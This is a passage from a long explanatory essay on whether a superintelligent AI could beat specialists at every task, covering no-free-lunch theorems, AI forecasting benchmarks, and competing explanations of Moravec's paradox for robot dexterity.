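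Even this ideal agent, AIXI, "does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment", as Genewein and colleagues put it, although no other agent has a higher weighted average. A story in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* shows how this can happen. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note and each "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying "yes" every time, but a "yes" to that note makes the stranger pull out a gun and shoot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live, even though "yes" was the better choice on the evidence.

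Specialists can also beat AIXI in a less contrived way. Genewein and colleagues remark that a more specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network of the kind behind today's language models, may do better on a particular benchmark. Such an algorithm suits the benchmark from the start, while AIXI has to allow for every computable world. If AIXI has seen the same training data, its total performance across all the tasks is guaranteed to overtake that of any more specialised algorithm once the set of tasks is broad enough, but the specialist may keep its lead on the original ones.

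### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, the first of which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, seem to rule out general intelligence. One version covers programs that learn from labelled examples to sort things into two classes. Averaged over every possible way of labelling the things, each such program correctly classifies 50% of the examples it has not yet seen.

This follows from counting. Suppose a spam filter has been trained on three emails, all of them spam, and has to classify a fourth. Only two ways of labelling the four emails fit the training data, one in which the fourth is spam and one in which it isn't. Whichever label the filter predicts is right in one of these two cases and wrong in the other, so a more sophisticated filter would do no better across both.

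Wolpert (2020), *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes two scientists choosing among the same learning methods. Both test every method on held-out data, but one keeps the method that does best and the other keeps the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the second scientist does as well as the first.

The no free lunch theorems average over all possible problems, but real-world problems are not a random draw from that set. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe the difference in terms of compression. At most one in 512 strings of random bits has a description that is ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Almost every dataset in the theorems' average therefore has no pattern to learn. Real data compress well, and data from different fields share some of the same simple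 structure. When Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of figures on subjects such as airline delays into images, networks designed to recognise pictures could still learn from them.

*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, explains when there is no free lunch in optimisation, the search for the input that gives the best value. If the problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average exactly when scrambling the values of any problem in the set gives another problem in the set. A set that contained a map of a real mountain range would also have to contain every jumbled version of it, with summits next to sea-level fields. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to be like that, so a climber who heads uphill has an advantage over one who wanders at random.

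Wolpert replies that the real world having structure does not establish which method suits it. A method does well to the extent that it fits the problems it is applied to, and anyone who recommends a preference for simplicity has assumed that those problems are simple. Legg and Hutter make that assumption openly by giving simple environments more weight in their score, so the theorems do not apply to it. A single system could still be good at a very wide range of real tasks, but its success would depend on how well it fits them, and a specialist may fit one of them more closely.

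### Missing skills, ceilings and limits

An agent can fail to come first for different reasons, and more intelligence helps with only some of them. In the example above, agent A scores zero in environment 3, although B's perfect score shows that a perfect score is possible. A lacks a skill that a better version of A could acquire.

On other tasks, there is a limit to how well anyone can do. In noughts and crosses, a player who makes no mistakes never loses, so even the best possible machine can only draw against a careful ten-year-old. Legg and Hutter give the extreme example of a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so a machine that did nothing would do as well as AIXI. Definitions of ASI that require superiority at "virtually all" tasks allow for such exceptions.

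Chance can also limit what anyone achieves. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to say "one" every time, which is right half the time. A superintelligence that could see only the results of earlier tosses would do no better. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, "two" is right 81% of the time and "one" only 18%, so a player who notices the bias does far better. The two games look alike at first. A player who keeps losing cannot be sure whether the losses are due to chance or to a pattern that a better player would have spotted.

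Missing information has a similar effect. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan suggests that a machine cannot quickly become superhuman at medical reasoning because it has only existing medical knowledge. It could run new experiments, but Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on living things, economies or the weather take time unless these systems can be simulated accurately. They also list physical limits on any computer, such as the speed of light and the energy needed to erase a bit of information.

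The amount of computation a task needs can also limit a machine. Narayanan cites the thousands of problems that computer scientists call NP-complete, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. 3-SAT is one of them. He writes that there are strong mathematical reasons to think these problems will always be hard for AI. The algorithms of October 2026 show that such limits can be less certain than they look, though OpenAI's algorithm does not speed up any real computation.

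Genewein and colleagues add that theoretical limits of this kind often concern the worst case, and that approximate answers are often good enough in practice. They conclude that it is hard to tell from these limits whether an ASI could, for instance, cure ageing.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Many people who expect superintelligence soon have chess in mind, according to Narayanan. On a podcast from the digital-rights group EFF, he described how chess programs started out weak, caught up with people and soon far surpassed them. He doubts that most real tasks will follow the same course. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people already perform close to the limit of what is possible in some important areas, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people in two such areas,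 forecasting political events and persuasion, especially when those people work in teams with the help of simple software.

Forecasting is the easier of the two to check because the outcomes eventually become known. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who always says 91% and is right 91% of the time scores about 0.08. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 on a benchmark called ForecastBench. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

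By July 2026, AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion that month in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which looks at the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. In the most recent round, humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Alexander called this a statistical dead heat because luck matters a great deal with only about fifty questions.

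Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the human forecasts on ForecastBench are two years old and that today's models are answering completely different questions. He wants a proper competition in which people and models answer the same questions. The Metaculus Cup comes closer to that, though it is small.

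Even a confirmed tie between AI and people would not settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people are near the ceiling in forecasting. If they are right, AI should stop improving once it matches people; otherwise, it should go on to surpass them, as it did in chess. As Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the two views predict the same result for 2026 but different results for the next few years. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.081 does not settle the question either, because nobody knows how much of it is due to chance.

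A small improvement also doesn't prove that the ceiling is close. Alexander discusses research in which prediction markets, where people bet on future events, improved forecasts of films' box-office takings by only 6%. But they were compared with a simple method that already used the number of screens each film was showing on and how often people searched for it on Google. That method captured most of the predictable variation, which left much less room for the markets to improve on it.

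Other critics go further. *AI is not normal technology* says that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress, argues that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and that the resulting models will make claims about what AI cannot do irrelevant. Self-improvement could supply missing skills, and it might reveal patterns in what had looked like noise, but it would not help anyone predict the toss of a fair coin.

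Since 2025, the evidence on forecasting has clearly weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because the gap they relied on has largely closed. But their prediction has not yet failed, since AI would have to clearly beat teams that have their own software, not just tie with individual superforecasters. Their prediction about persuasion is harder to judge because it concerns persuading people to act against their own interests. An experiment in which a chatbot shifts someone's opinion on a policy by a few points does not test that.

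### Building or borrowing a specialist

A general system can use other programs for tasks it does badly. A language model that plays chess badly can run the chess engine Stockfish, enter the position and play the move it returns. If no suitable program exists, a model that is good at programming can write one, or collect examples and train a new network. On this view, a sufficiently general system may lack a skill for a while but will eventually match every specialist.

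This is right for some tasks. It works best when there are fixed rules and a quick way to score an attempt, because the system can then make millions of attempts and learn from the results. Chess meets these conditions, but legal argument does not because, as Narayanan points out, a machine cannot write millions of arguments and find out at once which are good.

Choosing among tools is cheap if there are enough examples to test them on. Goldblum and colleagues found that a program that tries many learning methods on held-out data and keeps the best one loses little by having so many to choose from. A standard formula shows why. If a system tests $M$ tools on $n$ typical examples of the task, then with 95% confidence the true error rate of the tool it picks is higher than the measured one by at most

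$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 tools and 10,000 examples, that is 2.2 percentage points. With a million tools, it rises only to 2.9. But with 1,000 tools and ten examples, it is 70 points, which is almost no assurance. A general system can therefore choose well for a task that people have done and recorded thousands of times, but it has few examples to guide its choice when a task is new to everyone.

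Building a tool takes time and computing power, and someone has to check that it works. A system that must answer within a second cannot train a network first. The system also has to detect when it needs a tool. Fable 5.2, for example, could fix the faults in Mollick's poetry course within minutes, but only after he had complained about them. A borrowed tool also has its own weaknesses. Superhuman Go programs, for example, have lost to human players.

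Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, doubt that a generalist can keep up with specialists. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They expect that a system asked to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would match AlphaFold at proteins only if it specialised internally, for instance by sending each task to a separate part of the network. Training on several tasks at once can make a network worse at each if the tasks compete for the same capacity.

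That exception undermines much of the argument. If the separate parts belong to the system, the system as a whole can match the specialist, and a user may not care how. The argument is stronger when it is about limited resources. With a fixed budget, computing power used for laundry is not available for proteins, so a team that works on proteins alone should get further. The generalist's disadvantage shrinks when the tasks have something in common, because practice at one helps with the other.

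Matching a specialist is also different from beating it. If a language model and a person both use Stockfish, they will play equally well. To outplay the person, the model would have to build a better chess program than anyone else has. Tools also can't remove chance or the limit on how well a task can be done, and they help with missing information only if they can collect it.

The argument also needs a time limit. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, an ASI has at most a year to outdo the human experts, so a gap in its abilities doesn't count against it if it can build a tool to close the gap within that year, but a gap that would take five years to close does count.

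### Are people general?

Some researchers deny that even people have general intelligence. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that the whole idea was "complete BS". Human intelligence is highly specialised, he argued, and people seem general to themselves only because of an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. LeCun had made the same point in a talk in Paris in February, where he called AGI "kind of a misnomer", according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

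LeCun used chess as evidence. He said people are bad at it because they cannot hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory or go through them fast enough. Hassabis thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that a brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so could in theory learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data.

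The qualifier "enough time" is important. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions a second. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out the same calculation, but at one position a second, without rest, it would take more than eleven days to reproduce one second of the program's search. Hassabis is therefore right that a person could in principle do the calculation, though LeCun is also right that no one could win a game that way.

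LeCun took up the argument again in the 2026 paper on specialisation, written with Goldfeder and others. They say Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is good at chess only by comparison with other people. Even if brains are roughly Turing machines, they write, a brain with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People do not notice the rest because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

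They also use the no-free-lunch theorems against the Legg-Hutter score, arguing that a system with finite energy cannot do well at infinitely many tasks because it would have almost no energy for each. This assumes that the system divides its effort roughly evenly, which Legg and Hutter's weights do not require. In the example with three environments, an agent could earn 92% of the available score from the two simplest. The objection is sound against a machine that has to be excellent at everything, but not against one that only needs a high average.

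Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as a replacement for AGI. A system qualifies if it can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. It does not need to have all these skills at the same time, and the measure of progress is how fast it learns a new one. Goldfeder and colleagues leave others to decide which of the tasks that people cannot do are useful.

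## Theory: explanations for why easy human tasks are hard for machines

Goldfeder and colleagues also use Moravec's paradox as evidence that people are specialists. They argue that walking feels easy because human ancestors could not have survived without it, not because it is simple.

Other researchers point to the amount of computation a task needs, skills nobody can put into words, a shortage of recordings for machines to learn from, and the serious consequences of small mistakes in the physical world. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they imply different solutions. Faster chips should remove the difficulty if computing power is the obstacle, but they will not help much with a shortage of recordings until somebody makes more.

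### Evolution

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". He compared people to Olympic athletes at seeing and moving, so skilled that they make both look easy. Abstract thought, he wrote, was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people had not yet mastered it. It is therefore harder to build a robot that matches people at seeing and moving than to write a program that matches them at checkers, where they are more like beginners.

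If this is right, the older a skill is, the harder it should be to build into a machine. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, a newsletter for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) thinks age alone is not enough to make a skill hard to build. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. In Erdil's view, the skill must also have made a large difference to survival and reproduction, so that natural selection kept improving it. Communicating well gives an animal little advantage if the rest of its species does it badly, whereas seeing a predator is useful whatever the others can do.

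The human genome is too small to specify these skills in any detail. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each is 750 megabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth as much. Erdil concludes that evolution shaped the brain's layout, its methods of learning and a few basic instincts, and that each person learns the rest within a lifetime. On this view, people inherit very good ways of learning to see and move. A machine with a worse way of learning might still catch up with much more data.

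Erdil also argues that the paradox is surprising because people judge how hard something is by how much better the best performers are than everyone else. One mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as their neighbour's. Where natural selection has acted strongly on an ability for a long time, nearly everyone is good at it, so it looks easy. Erdil therefore treats a large gap between the best people and the average person, after the same amount of training, as one sign among many that machines should learn a task relatively early.

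Robot acrobatics seem to fit the evolutionary explanation. Speakers at a conference in December 2025 warned that many robots that could do a backflip still struggled to climb stairs or fetch a glass of water, Fortune (2025) reported. Most people would find the backflip much harder. But a backflip is much the same movement every time, on a floor the engineers have chosen, while staircases and glasses vary. The example therefore fits a simpler explanation equally well, that machines struggle with variety. Nobody has measured how strongly natural selection acted on fetching water, so it is easy to fit the evolutionary explanation to whatever robots turn out to be bad at.

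Narayanan calls the evolutionary argument "highly dubious" in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Moravec accepted that reasoning rests on much older abilities, but Narayanan suspects it may not be a separate skill at all, in which case nobody can build it without the rest. The reasoning programs Moravec praised included STRIPS, from the 1970s, which worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs did well only where someone could state every rule, and failed on everyday problems, which need common sense. Under the paradox, common sense is hard for machines, so Narayanan concludes that reasoning was never easy for them either. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are far beyond anything STRIPS could do, but mathematics has explicit rules, so they don't answer this objection for law or management.

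### Computing power

Moravec had a second explanation, which he could put numbers on. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. About a million fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each reports whether there is an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. That makes ten million detections a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each one:

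$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

Engineers of the time measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

$$1{,}000 \text{ MIPS} \times 100{,}000 = 10^8 \text{ MIPS} = 10^{14} \text{ instructions per second}$$

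People cannot use this power for arithmetic. Moravec put a person's general calculating ability at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second. From 1960 to 1990, most AI researchers worked on computers of about 1 MIPS. Such a machine was at least a million times faster than a person at sums but a thousand times slower than a retina at processing images. On these figures, programs would be expected to learn algebra before they learned to see.

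The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. A patch of tissue one centimetre square and half a millimetre thick has a thirty-thousandth of the brain's volume. Moravec described the retina as smaller than a centimetre square, so his factor of 100,000 is possible but rough. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10 trillion instructions a second. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The neuron counts in the 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only one trillion instructions a second.

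The answer can therefore change by a factor of 100 depending on how one scales. Computers were then doubling in power every twelve to eighteen months, so a hundredfold error moves the forecast date by only seven to ten years.

Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which was roughly Kasparov's equal, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate evidence for that fraction, and a different one would have supported a different estimate equally well.

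He predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He compared human abilities to a landscape and computers to a rising flood. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, already under water, and chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, which the water had just reached. Movement, hand-eye coordination and social life were the peaks, which he expected the flood to cover within another fifty years.

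The hardware arrived roughly when Moravec predicted. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods of estimating this. He gave little weight to scaling up from the retina, because it differs too much from the rest of the brain, but his estimate was only ten times Moravec's. He thought $10^{15}$ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. He counted additions and multiplications, which are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions. A chip that cost about $10,000, roughly ten times the price Moravec had in mind, could already do $10^{14}$ operations a second.

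That chip did not give robots human dexterity. Carlsmith had warned that the right software might be very hard to create, and that training a system takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network needed about $10^{10}$ operations to classify a picture and $10^{19}$ to learn how. Erdil calculated that a human brain performing between $10^{14}$ and $10^{16}$ operations a second would perform between $10^{23}$ and $10^{25}$ in a billion seconds, or about thirty years. Erdil estimated that by the end of 2024 leading AI systems had used more computation than that, and much more data, yet they were still worse than people at many things. The brain must therefore have better algorithms for those tasks. A shortage of computing power is a good explanation for the limits of robots in the 1980s, but a much weaker one for their limits in the 2020s.

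### Skills people cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist and philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." A person can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Computers had replaced people at routine work that someone could write down as instructions, but not at cleaning a room, because no one could say exactly how they did it.

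Minsky made much the same point about the mind in general, writing that people notice simple mental processes that work badly more than complicated ones that work perfectly. A programmer who wants a computer to do long division can use the rules they learned in school, but they have no rules to copy for telling a cup from a bowl because nobody taught them how to do it.

As long as programmers wrote every rule by hand, a machine could do only what someone could explain. Learning from examples removes that limit. Moravec described the change in 1998, when it was well under way. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Later programs, running on computers ten times as fast, learned unusual typefaces from samples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings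 by thousands of volunteers, who could provide examples of a "b" without knowing how they pronounced it.

Forecasters were slow to adjust. In their well-known 2013 forecast of which jobs computers would take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that programmers would have to plan explicitly for every contingency. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* counts the forecast among the predictions that later learning methods overturned.

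Polanyi's obstacle partly remains, because machines can learn a skill from examples only if the examples contain it. Language models learn first from text, which records only what people managed to put into words. Recipes, for example, tell the cook to knead the dough until it feels right, but they don't convey that feeling. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) accepts that text may carry tacit knowledge poorly, but argues that combining text with images and other signals can supply more of it. It holds that a machine could in theory acquire physical intuition without a body, though having one makes the problem much easier. Tacit skill would then remain an obstacle mainly where nobody has recorded people using it.

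### Data and feedback

There are very few recordings of what hands do compared with the data available for training language models. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial for *Science Robotics*, wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. A robot needs video paired with the commands that moved its motors. People usually record this by steering a robot by remote control through the same task, such as folding a towel, over and over. In August 2025, the largest such dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings and had taken a little under a year to collect. He wrote that at that pace, general-purpose robots would arrive in 100,000 years.

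He did not mean this as a forecast, since the pace depends on how many robots are recording. A hundred thousand robots working without a break would collect 100,000 years of data in one year, at great expense. A robot may also need less data than a language model. Children learn to use their hands in a few years, so a better way of learning could reduce the amount needed. A robot can also start from a model that has already learned from the internet what a towel is. But the calculation does show that robot builders could not do what had worked for language and download recordings that already existed.

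Goldberg considers two substitutes, online video and simulation. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry, but it is extremely difficult to recover the exact movement of a finger in three dimensions from a flat picture. In simulation, a robot practises in a virtual world. This works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but badly for handling objects, because the result depends on tiny changes of shape and on friction from surface details too small to measure. Movements that look right in the simulation can fail on a real object.

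This explains the backflips without relying on evolutionary history. Unlike the evolutionary explanation, it also predicts that robots should learn to walk well before they learn to use their hands, even though both skills are old and nearly everyone has them.

Goldberg proposes combining learning with traditional engineering, putting robots to work on narrow jobs and keeping the data they produce. He has a stake in this approach because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which uses it in parcel-sorting machines. In four years, the company's robots recorded 22 years of data. That is far more than the one-year dataset, but it all comes from parcel sorting, and a general-purpose robot needs varied data as well as a large amount.

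Brooks doubts that more video would be enough. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he criticised the robot makers Tesla and Figure for trying to teach robots to use their hands from films of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger, and films record none of what they sense. Brooks describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish researcher who studies touch. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after the researchers have numbed her fingertips, she fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes about four times as long.

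Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text partly because engineers already knew how to record them and which parts mattered. Speech recognisers usually start from short slices of sound split into bands of pitch, rather than from the raw sound. This technique comes from decades of work on compressing voices for telephone lines. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, or a standard way to record it, send it to someone else or play it back.

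The match videos are weaker evidence than they seem, because the woman had learned to light matches with full sensation and lost it only minutes before, so she had no time to find another method. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that a machine that never had touch might learn to rely on its cameras. Another mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from a factory worker's, and that nobody can find the right object by sight in a bag they cannot see into. His prediction may hold for such tasks, but it already looks too strong for others. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whose objections to vision-only training Brooks quotes with approval, later told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do without touch.

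Quick feedback is also scarce for physical tasks. A computer can check a formal proof automatically, but a robot that takes thirty seconds to fold a towel would need 347 days of nonstop work to fold one a million times. After each attempt, a person or machine would also have to judge the result and crumple the towel again.

### Small errors and slow reactions

Even a well-trained robot can make mistakes it cannot undo, such as dropping a glass, whereas a language model can delete a wrong line. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can determine whether the robot drops the glass.

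Contact makes small errors dangerous because stiff machines turn them into large forces. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) uses the example of a robot arm writing on a whiteboard. For more than forty years, roboticists have programmed such arms to behave as if an imaginary spring connected them to their target. The force is then the stiffness of the spring multiplied by the error:

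$$F = kx$$

If the robot misjudges the position of the board by five millimetres, a stiff spring of 10,000 newtons per metre makes it press with 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag, which ruins the pen. With a soft spring of 200 newtons per metre, it presses with one newton and keeps writing. But someone has to know in advance how soft the spring should be in each direction, and the right softness is different for an egg, a door handle and a person's arm.

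Most newer robots learn which positions to move to and control force only indirectly. Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot would need to learn force control. Robots often work around this by moving slowly, which keeps the forces small. That works for loading a shelf but not for catching a falling cup.

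Balance is another case where waiting makes things worse. A standing robot is a little like a pole balanced on its end. If its weight is at height $h$ and it starts to tip from an angle $\theta_0$, then while the angle is small it grows as

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and $\cosh$ is a function that starts at 1 and soon grows exponentially. With the weight one metre up, a lean of one degree is still only 1.05 degrees after a tenth of a second. After a full second it is more than eleven degrees. A controller that corrects the lean many times a second has an easy job, while one that needs several seconds to decide will find the robot on the floor. A slow language model could still direct such a robot if a faster program kept it upright, much as a passenger can tell a driver where to turn.

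Mistakes also add up over a long chore. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and no mistake can be undone, a chore of a hundred steps succeeds only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do much better, but some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone.

Learning by trial and error is also hard for robots because failures can damage them. Sangbae Kim, who designs robots at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that people had tried this approach on legged robots before, but that with conventional motors "the robot just breaks". Springier electric motors that survive a knock, along with practice in simulation, helped to change this. Falls can also injure people. Brooks advises staying three metres away from a full-size walking humanoid, because a robot twice as tall as another has eight times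 the mass, and its legs can strike hard if it falls.

Unlike the data gap, this difficulty would remain even if robot builders had unlimited recordings. Russ Tedrake, also at MIT, doubts that the hardware is the problem. Today's robots are "incredibly capable" when a person steers them by remote control, he told Quanta Magazine, so most of what is missing must be in the software that controls them.

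### Narayanan's critique

All five explanations assume that the paradox is real, but Narayanan says nobody has shown that it is. Testing it would mean taking a fair sample of tasks, rating how hard each is for people and for machines, and checking whether the two ratings go in opposite directions. As far as he could find, nobody has done this, even though researchers have repeated the claim for decades.

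He thinks it seems true because of which tasks researchers talk about. The table below arranges his examples.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; playing noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Every day, programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and nobody writes papers about them. Tasks that are hard for both attract little serious work because hardly anyone makes progress. Tasks that are hard for only one of the two are interesting. People can play football, which proves that the task is possible and makes it a good goal for researchers. Searching the web is hard for people but easy for machines, and a machine that does it is worth a great deal of money.

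A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each box. How hard a task is for people then reveals nothing about how hard it is for machines, and the correlation between the two is zero. Now suppose researchers discuss every task in the two interesting boxes but only a fraction $k$ of those in the dull ones. Among the tasks they discuss, the correlation is

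$$-\frac{1-k}{1+k}$$

If they discuss one dull task in ten, this comes to $-0.82$, a very strong negative relationship. If they discuss half, it is still $-0.33$. Someone who learned about AI only from those discussions would conclude that tasks easy for people are hard for machines and vice versa, although no such pattern exists among the 400 tasks.

Narayanan also points out that the list of examples has changed. Computer vision was a standard illustration of the paradox until around 2012, when deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, suddenly made machines much better at recognising objects. He writes that most of the scientific ideas were in place before *Mind Children* came out, but researchers had not yet begun to run them on graphics chips. Because people stop citing tasks once machines master them, the paradox cannot be used to predict which task will be next.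 Narayanan worries that people who trust it will be too alarmed about superhuman reasoning and too relaxed about robots, where a breakthrough could come just as suddenly.

The history of computer vision counts against treating Moravec's paradox as a permanent rule, but it supports one of his explanations. Moravec argued that vision was hard for computers because they were too slow, and it stopped being hard when they became fast enough.

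The best reply to Narayanan came from a reader of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published his essay. The reader argued that nobody meant the claim to cover every task, and that it expresses the irony that a simple computer can play chess but cannot fill a dishwasher. Moravec's own wording supports this, since it covered only a few skills. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) uses the paradox in the same way. The company wrote that language models could by then solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, but could not write down the answer with a pencil.

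Selection also has trouble explaining why early researchers were surprised. They predicted that machines would master vision soon after algebra, before anyone knew whether vision would be hard for machines, so the later choice of examples cannot be why the prediction failed. Their sense of what was easy misled them, at least for the tasks they cared about. This claim is narrower than the slogan that tasks easy for people are hard for machines, and it gives no reason to expect the next easy-looking task to be hard.

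Another reader suggested looking at how much information a task involves. Four bits can record what is on each of the 64 squares of a chessboard, so the position fits in 32 bytes. A colour photograph with a million pixels takes three million bytes before compression, and still leaves out most of what there is to know about a flower. This difference would explain why machines managed chess before gardening, without relying on how either task feels to a person.

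### Forecasting with the paradox

Erdil uses the paradox to predict which work AI will automate sooner, although Narayanan thinks it cannot serve that purpose. In the December 2024 newsletter, Erdil predicted that AI would automate several kinds of work sooner, wholly or in part: the abstract side of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing novels and composing music, and much of what senior managers do at a desk. Erdil expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to hold out longer, but not teachers and pharmacists, whose work happens in person but does not require unusual dexterity.

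The part about mathematics has held up so far. Less than two years later, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Someone relying on the opposite rule, that machines would do the easy things first, would not have expected that.

This is still only modest evidence for the evolutionary explanation. Language models could already write code in December 2024, so part of the ranking was observable by then. Erdil also considered training data in addition to evolution, and expected machines to master tasks sooner if they could train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Plenty of such data exists for software but little for plumbing, so a forecaster who looked only at what people had recorded, without using Moravec's argument, would have produced much the same list.

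Robots controlled by general language models are a better test of these explanations, because the same model does the planning and controls at least some of the movement. The explanations lead to different predictions about where such a robot will fail and what will improve it.

| Explanation | What to expect from the robot | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Plans a chore well but sees and moves badly; learns last the skills that nearly everyone has | Skilled handling of objects before competent planning |
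| Computing power | Improves steadily as chips get faster and models get larger, even without new recordings | Much more computation brings little improvement |
| Tacit skill | Can explain how to fold a shirt but not fold one; improves after watching or practising | A model trained almost entirely on text handles objects well at the first attempt |
| Data and feedback | Walks before it can use its hands; does best at tasks with many recordings or an automatic score; finds tasks that depend on touch hardest | Quick mastery of delicate handling with few recordings and no sense of touch |
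| Errors and reactions | Does best when it chooses goals and a faster program moves the limbs; succeeds more often when it can go slowly and try again | A slow model balances the robot or catches falling objects without a faster program |

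## Tests on a screen: puzzles, images and board games

A robot that fails to put a cup away may have misread its camera image, lost track of its plan or moved its hand a centimetre too far. Tests on a screen require no physical movement, and some present the puzzle as text so that the machine doesn't have to interpret images either. Any mistake on a text puzzle must therefore come from reasoning, learning or memory.

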